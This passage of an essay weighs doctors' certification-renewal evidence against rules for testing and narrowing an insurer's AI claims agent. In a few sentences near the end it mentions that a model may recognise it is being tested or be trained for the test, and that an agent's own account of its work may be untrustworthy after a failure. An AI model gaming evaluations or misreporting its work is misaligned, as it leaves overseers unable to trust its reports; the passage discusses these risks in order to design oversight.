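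Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* attacks the study for this timing, for covering only doctors who had chosen the new test, and for having three authors who work for ABIM. It calls the difference in deaths "pure noise". That goes too far, since the confidence interval excludes zero, but the interval is wide (0.5 to 7.7 deaths per 1,000). The critique also reports that the middle two quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths than the bottom one. The test therefore identified a weak group but hardly distinguished among the rest. That may be enough for an insurer deciding whose permissions to narrow.

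ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) covers nearly 900,000 patients of 7,089 internists. It reports that 28.6% of the top scorers' patients received at least one test or treatment that rarely helps, compared with 31% of the bottom scorers' patients. The lead author, an ABIM researcher, left open whether doctors who raise their scores will order fewer of these services. Researchers from the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada reviewed 44 studies and, according to ABIM, found that doctors with better examination results tended to provide better care. Their review included licensing and first certification, so it is not specifically about renewal.

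*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024), a randomised trial with 26,258 family doctors and trainees, is the strongest evidence that frequent testing has an effect. Some participants saw six of their earlier questions again, once or twice, with priority for questions they had answered wrongly but confidently. They later answered 58% of such questions correctly, compared with 43% in the group without repeats. At least a year after the repeats ended, both groups answered rewritten versions of the questions. The group that had seen repeats scored 58%, and the other group scored 52%. Testing improved the doctors' knowledge, but the trial did not measure whether their patients benefited.

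Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, surveyed 1,015 endocrinologists about the new format. About 95% said they had learned something from it, and 54% said they had changed how they care for patients or planned to. These results are self-reported, and six of the seven authors work for ABIM.

The insurer could give its claims officer a short test every quarter and repeat the types of claim she was confidently wrong about. ABIM lets participants use reference works and AI tools, which makes sense because doctors will have them at work. The insurer should not copy that rule, because its officer may have to take over from the AI.

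In August, ABMS (2026), the boards' umbrella organisation, announced $300,000 in research grants to four independent investigators, whose work may provide new evidence. *Sensible Medicine* would prefer a randomised trial comparing ABIM's tests with ordinary continuing education.

### What renewal costs doctors

In a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 doctors, cited by the American Board of Medical Specialties, only 24% thought renewal activities were relevant to their patients, and 14% thought them worth the time and effort. When ABIM added fees and more frequent requirements in 2014, petitions against the changes gathered more than 22,000 signatures, according to Peri and Eisenberg. The newer tests seem to have resolved the complaint about relevance, at least in anaesthesiology. Doctors there rated 95% of the questions as relevant to their practice, according to the specialty's board (ABA, 2026).

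Some doctors leave practice instead of renewing. Medical Economics describes one who retired from clinical medicine in 2020, at 63, because he would not renew for a third time. His patients lost their doctor whether or not his skills had declined.

By 2019, 15 states had passed laws against renewal requirements. Six of these laws stop hospitals, insurers and licensing boards from requiring renewal, while the other nine restrict only licensing boards. In *Anti-Maintenance of Certification and Elderly Physician Supply*, Shakya, Nepal and Timmons (2024) compared the states before and after the laws passed. They estimated that the laws raised the share of practising doctors aged 60 or over by 3.5%, or about 6% where the ban covered all three groups.

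Strictly, these figures are increases in the odds that a practising doctor is at least 60. In a simpler model in the paper, the effect is 0.7 to 1 percentage point, on a base of about 28%. A separate estimate for the number of older doctors shows increases of about 5% and 9%.

Chance could account for much of this. As a check, Shakya and colleagues assigned the laws to states at random 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. Both of their main estimates fell within the range that covered 95% of the random results. They read the check as supporting the larger estimate, but an effect within that range is weak evidence. The data also don't show whether the doctors who stayed on were still good at their jobs, so it is unclear whether renewal had been driving away useful doctors or filtering out those whose skills had faded.

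### When contraction costs more than it saves

A contraction can cost more than the errors it prevents, even when the agent's performance has really declined. On the earlier figures, reviewing small claims saves money only if the agent errs on more than 5% of them. If its error rate rises from 1% to 3% and the officer has to approve all 100 payments a day, her reviews cost $1,000 a day and save $600, leaving the insurer $400 a day worse off than if it had let the agent keep making the payments without review.

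A narrower contraction can turn this loss into a gain. Suppose the extra errors are all on burst-pipe claims, of which there are 20 a day. The agent then makes 2.2 errors a day on those claims, a rate of 11%. Reviewing only them costs $200 and saves $440. Unless the failure is dangerous, the insurer should therefore spend a day or two finding where the errors are before it contracts a permission.

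After a false alarm, a day of full review still costs $1,000 but saves only $200, because the agent is making no more errors than usual. With the lower of the two alarm limits compared earlier, the insurer would get about 1.3 false alarms a year. If real declines happen once a year, more than half of all alarms would be false.

The officer also has limited time. At ten minutes each, 100 approvals a day would take nearly 17 hours. In an eight-hour day she gets through 48 and leaves 52 people waiting, so after a five-day week 260 claims are in the queue. She could keep up if the insurer lowered the agent's limit only far enough to send her 40 claims a day. She could also check a sample after the payments go out, which delays nobody but can't stop a wrong payment.

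### Work that stops halfway

Narrowing a permission can also leave work unfinished. If an insurer suspends its agent after the agent has booked a hotel for a family with a flooded house but before it has paid, the family may lose the room. If the agent has already sent a plumber half of what he is owed, an officer who doesn't know about that payment may pay him the full amount.

The number of unfinished claims roughly equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes. If 100 claims arrive a day and each takes three days, about 300 are open when the agent stops. An officer who needs 15 minutes to work out what the agent has done on each would spend 75 hours on this before settling anything. If the agent had kept a short record of promises made, money sent and steps remaining, she might need only three minutes a claim, or 15 hours in total.

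After an ordinary rise in errors, the insurer can stop giving the agent new claims and let it finish the open ones, with the officer approving each payment. After a serious failure, the insurer has to stop the agent's work on open claims too. The written records matter most then, and software outside the agent should keep them, since the insurer can no longer trust the agent's own account.

### Supervised return or suspension

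Suspending a person can also weaken her skills, because she gets no practice while she waits. Suppose the officer fails her renewal test by 0.2 standard deviations, and the insurer bars her from settling claims until the next test in six months. At the average rate in Tatel's review of skill loss, 0.08 standard deviations a month, her accuracy would fall by another 0.48, leaving her 0.68 below the pass mark, more than three times her original shortfall. Tatel's figures come from physical skills, so the size of the decline is only a guess for claims work, but a rule like this could make a small lapse permanent.

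ABIM lets doctors with lapsed certificates regain them by completing a five-year cycle of the quarterly assessment. Five years would be too long if doctors had to stop working, but they can keep treating patients because they still have their licence to practise. The officer cannot keep settling claims after losing her permission unless the insurer arranges a way for her to do so, for example by having a colleague approve each claim before payment. American reactor operators who have worked too few shifts return under a similar arrangement.

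Supervised work also produces the evidence the insurer needs. Suppose a practised officer errs on 2% of claims and an unpractised one on 8%. Wald's sequential test, with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing an officer and a 5% risk of wrongly holding one back, would clear the officer after 47 correct claims in a row. At ten claims a day, she could be working unsupervised again in about a week. Having a colleague check each claim for half an hour, at $60 an hour, would cost about $1,400. If she errs on 8% of claims, she would make about four errors in 47, and a colleague who catches eight in ten would miss fewer than one on average.

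None of the studies of doctors compared supervised return with suspension, so the case for supervision rests on this sort of reasoning. That reasoning fails if the supervisor can't catch the harm in time. An officer whom the insurer suspects of fraud should not keep working under a colleague who trusts her, and an agent that sends medical files to strangers should not keep working under observation. A practice environment is safer in such cases. The officer or agent can work through real past claims there but can't pay anyone or contact a claimant.

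### Which lessons carry over to software

A suspended agent loses no skill, so the argument for keeping a person in practice does not apply to it. The insurer can also test a copy on hundreds of stored claims in an afternoon while the original keeps working. The agent therefore loses none of the working time that doctors complain of losing, and it will not retire early to avoid a test. Evidence that renewal is a heavy burden on doctors is thus a poor argument against testing software often.

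In medicine, the benefit of testing with the best evidence is that doctors learn from it. A model with fixed weights doesn't change when it is tested, so this benefit doesn't carry over either. If the agent is allowed to write notes on its mistakes, the test might improve it or make it worse, so the insurer should discard the notes or test the agent again with them. If the agent keeps no notes, a test helps only if the insurer acts on the result by repairing the agent, replacing it or narrowing its permissions.

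The link between doctors' scores and their patients' outcomes is also weak support for testing agents, because a vendor can train a model for the test and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The insurer has to check for itself whether agents that score higher on its test also make fewer errors on live claims.

The warning about selection applies to agents too. A vendor that volunteers for yearly testing probably also checks its updates more carefully, so if its agents make fewer errors, the test may not be the reason. To find out whether the test helps, an insurer should compare agents that were required to take it with agents that were not, as Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues did with doctors.

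A failed renewal test can remove more capacity at once when software does the work. The insurer loses a tenth of its capacity if one of ten officers fails, but if the agent fails, every copy fails on the same day and the officers may suddenly have to do all its work. The insurer should therefore schedule the agent's test well before its permission expires and keep an earlier version that has passed and can replace it.

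Software also allows an experiment that would be impossible with doctors. An insurer that has kept old versions of its agent, along with audited claims from the same months, can replay a year of claims under different renewal rules. It might compare testing every 54 days with testing after each update, and count the wrong payments, false alarms and hours of review under each. The old versions must still run, so the insurer would need its vendor to agree to keep them available after newer models replace them.
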